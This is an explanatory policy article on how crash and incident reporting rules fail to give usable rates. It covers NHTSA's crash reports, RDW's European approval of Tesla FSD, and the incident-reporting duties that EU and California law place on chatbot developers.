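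### Why the reports can't give a crash rate

NHTSA expects about 3,704 new Level 2 crash reports a year and 5,425 for the higher levels, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. These numbers don't show that driver assistance is safer, partly because the difference in reporting rules inflates the count for driverless cars. Mileage also differs. Drivers have covered more than ten billion miles with Tesla's FSD alone, while Waymo had driven only 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* confirms that companies don't have to report their mileage or even their number of vehicles, so the register offers no way to adjust for mileage.

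Even with mileage data, Level 2 crash reports would not be comparable across carmakers, because some carmakers learn of crashes automatically while others depend on customers to tell them. If two companies' cars each had 100 reportable crashes in 500 million miles, but one company heard about all of them and the other about only 20, the second would appear five times safer. NHTSA warns against assuming that the reports are statistically representative of all crashes.

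In spring 2026, several organisations asked NHTSA to change the order. NHTSA rejected the proposals in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published on 26 May. It said the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also said that collecting mileage would change that focus and add to companies' work, and that it can request mileage when it investigates. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control.

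The early-warning argument has some merit, since a single crash can reveal a defect. But if crash reports about a system double, NHTSA needs to know whether its mileage doubled too. The extra work looks small for companies that already track mileage. If all 106 companies spent two hours a month on a mileage report, that would take about 2,500 hours a year, or 13% more than NHTSA's estimate for the whole order. Reporting mileage would be much harder for carmakers whose vehicles don't transmit such data. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to ask for mileage data.

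### What companies keep confidential, and why

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a crash report: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. Outsiders need the version to tell whether an update changed the number of crashes, and the description to repeat the kind of sorting Teoh and colleagues did. NHTSA keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel decides whether the request is justified.

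In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal say Tesla is the only company that routinely asks to keep crash details confidential. They also ask why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. That overstates the problem, because companies can't claim confidentiality for fields such as the month, type of road and severity of injury. Redactions also aren't unique to Tesla. Teoh and colleagues found them in nearly all the descriptions of driverless crashes they read, although some may have hidden only personal information.

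For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of autonomous-vehicle companies about why companies rarely share data on crashes and near misses. The datasets are expensive to prepare and can reveal how a company builds and improves its software. Interviewees also saw knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage. These are understandable reasons to protect detailed recordings, but they apply much less to total mileage. Monthly mileage for each city might show competitors where a company is expanding, but it would reveal little about how the software works. Waymo already publishes its mileage by city.

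### What the senators and the Insurance Institute want

In their letter, the senators urged NHTSA to require companies to report their mileage, number of vehicles, road types and operating conditions, and the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also asked for reports of incidents that aren't crashes, such as cars blocking ambulances or passing stopped school buses.

The letter asked NHTSA to say by 6 July whether it had:

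- checked Tesla's claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving;
- asked Tesla for the underlying data and methods;
- assessed Tesla's five-second window for counting crashes; and
- examined whether Tesla misses crashes when a car can't transmit a signal.

NHTSA had already addressed some of this in the May notice, where it declined to collect data on mileage or near misses and said that marketing claims were beyond the notice's scope. The Federal Trade Commission usually handles deceptive advertising, but the senators did not address this letter to it.

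A law could compel a regulator to collect data, which a letter from two senators can't do. Senator Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January 2026, which would make NHTSA require reporting of mileage, unplanned stops and injuries, according to a press release from his office (2026). The release describes the bill as covering autonomous vehicles. If that excludes Level 2 systems, the bill would not fill the gap in the evidence on FSD.

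Teoh and colleagues, who had to sort through 1,692 overlapping records, make more detailed proposals for driverless cars:

| Proposal | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| Mileage by month, place and mode of operation | Only Waymo's mileage was detailed enough for their comparison |
| One record per crash, or a label for the best record | Updates and reports from several companies can make one crash look like many |
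| The standard KABCO injury scale | The order's injury categories don't match those in police data |
| Standard codes for damage and type of crash | "Minor damage" can mean a scratch or a broken headlight |
| A ban on redacting an entire description | Researchers can't judge how serious the crash was |

American police use the KABCO scale to classify injuries, from K for killed to O for no apparent injury. Mode of operation means whether the car was driverless or supervised, and whether any supervisor was in the car or elsewhere.

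These changes would let researchers calculate comparable rates for Waymo's competitors by city and month. Researchers still could not reproduce Waymo's finer matching, which requires mileage by small area and hour of day. A similar rule for driver assistance would need to cover miles driven in the same cars with the system on and off, separated by road type.

### Tesla's application in Europe

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them afterwards. In the European Union, a member state's authority must approve a vehicle or system in advance. Tesla sought approval for FSD through RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

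While seeking European approval, Tesla gave Dutch and Swedish regulators its own American statistics. On one slide, it claimed that cars using FSD went more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, according to a Reuters investigation described in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026). That figure has several faults, including comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. Tesla's *Article 39* document for European regulators was more cautious.

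RDW approved FSD for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. After the Reuters investigation appeared in June, RDW denied that Tesla had given it misleading data (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*). The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

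RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a much broader basis for the decision than Tesla's slide. Over more than 18 months, RDW did over 1,000 runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also compared data from FSD test cars driven in Europe with data from recent Teslas that lacked FSD. RDW's experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed its statistical analysis. RDW had said in April that the American and European versions of FSD were not comparable, so it had good reason not to rely on American crash rates.

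The European comparison avoids the problem of old cars in Tesla's American benchmark. But in its explanation, RDW mentions only 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) of European driving with FSD. At Tesla's American rate for manual driving, one major collision per 2.2 million miles, the expected number over that distance is about 0.5. Even a record with no major collisions would therefore be weak evidence about how often FSD has them. The data may be more useful for more common events, such as hard braking or drivers taking over. RDW doesn't say who drove the test cars, and trained testers could make the system look safer than ordinary owners would.

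RDW's tests can show how FSD handles chosen situations, including ones that early customers might avoid, but not how often owners will meet those situations or how well they will supervise the system after months of use. To help with this, RDW has made Tesla report on the system's performance monthly instead of yearly.

By the time RDW published its explanation, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres since approval "without any relevant incidents". At Tesla's American rate for manual driving, that distance would involve about seven major collisions, so having none would be encouraging. But RDW doesn't define a relevant incident or say whether it includes crashes that other drivers caused. The American rate is also a poor benchmark for Dutch roads. The cars had averaged only about 600 kilometres each, so many drivers were still new to the system.

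RDW has also weakened its safety claim. In April it said that strict driver monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in a later explanation it said "at least as safe". RDW did not claim in either statement that FSD is safer than manual driving, and the evidence on older Nissans and BMWs suggests that matching other driver-assistance systems may not be enough to establish that.

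Outsiders can't check the comparison because RDW treats some of the evidence as commercially sensitive. Tesla asked RDW to promise that the data would never become public, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026). RDW could protect technical details while publishing the mileage, incident counts, definitions and margins of error.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) raised concerns about hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system starts itself. ETSC said that some of FSD's functions seemed to go beyond what forthcoming international rules would allow.

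EU-wide approval of Tesla Assisted Driving, as Tesla now calls the system in Europe, needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states (55%), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands with national approvals, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). The member states had not voted on EU-wide approval as of 1 December 2026, but ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) said they might on 15 December.

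### What chatbot developers must report

The EU and California have created reporting duties for AI developers, mostly for severe incidents:

| Rule | What developers report | Measure of use required with the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | None |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | None |
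| California's Senate Bill 243 | Yearly number of crisis-service referrals by companion chatbots | None |

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, developers report a death linked to a model within 10 days and serious harm to someone's health within 15. Their reports to regulators describe the harm, the model's role and any related pattern of near misses. These reports could reveal a dangerous fault, but they don't include the number of users or conversations.

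California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, covers rarer events, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A chatbot that encouraged one user to commit suicide would not normally qualify. The state's emergency office is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, but these also won't show how much the systems are used.

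Senate Bill 243 deals more directly with the harms that worry chatbot users' families. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. But this count can mislead even when a regulator knows how many people use each chatbot. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users, of whom 1,000 express suicidal thoughts. If one refers 900 of them to a crisis line and the other refers 300, the operator of the chatbot that responded better will report three times as many referrals. A regulator would also need to know how many users expressed suicidal thoughts and how many of those received no referral.

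Some developers must publish user numbers under a different law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to report their average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. That figure can't be used to calculate an incident rate for all of ChatGPT, because it covers only one feature and doesn't count conversations.
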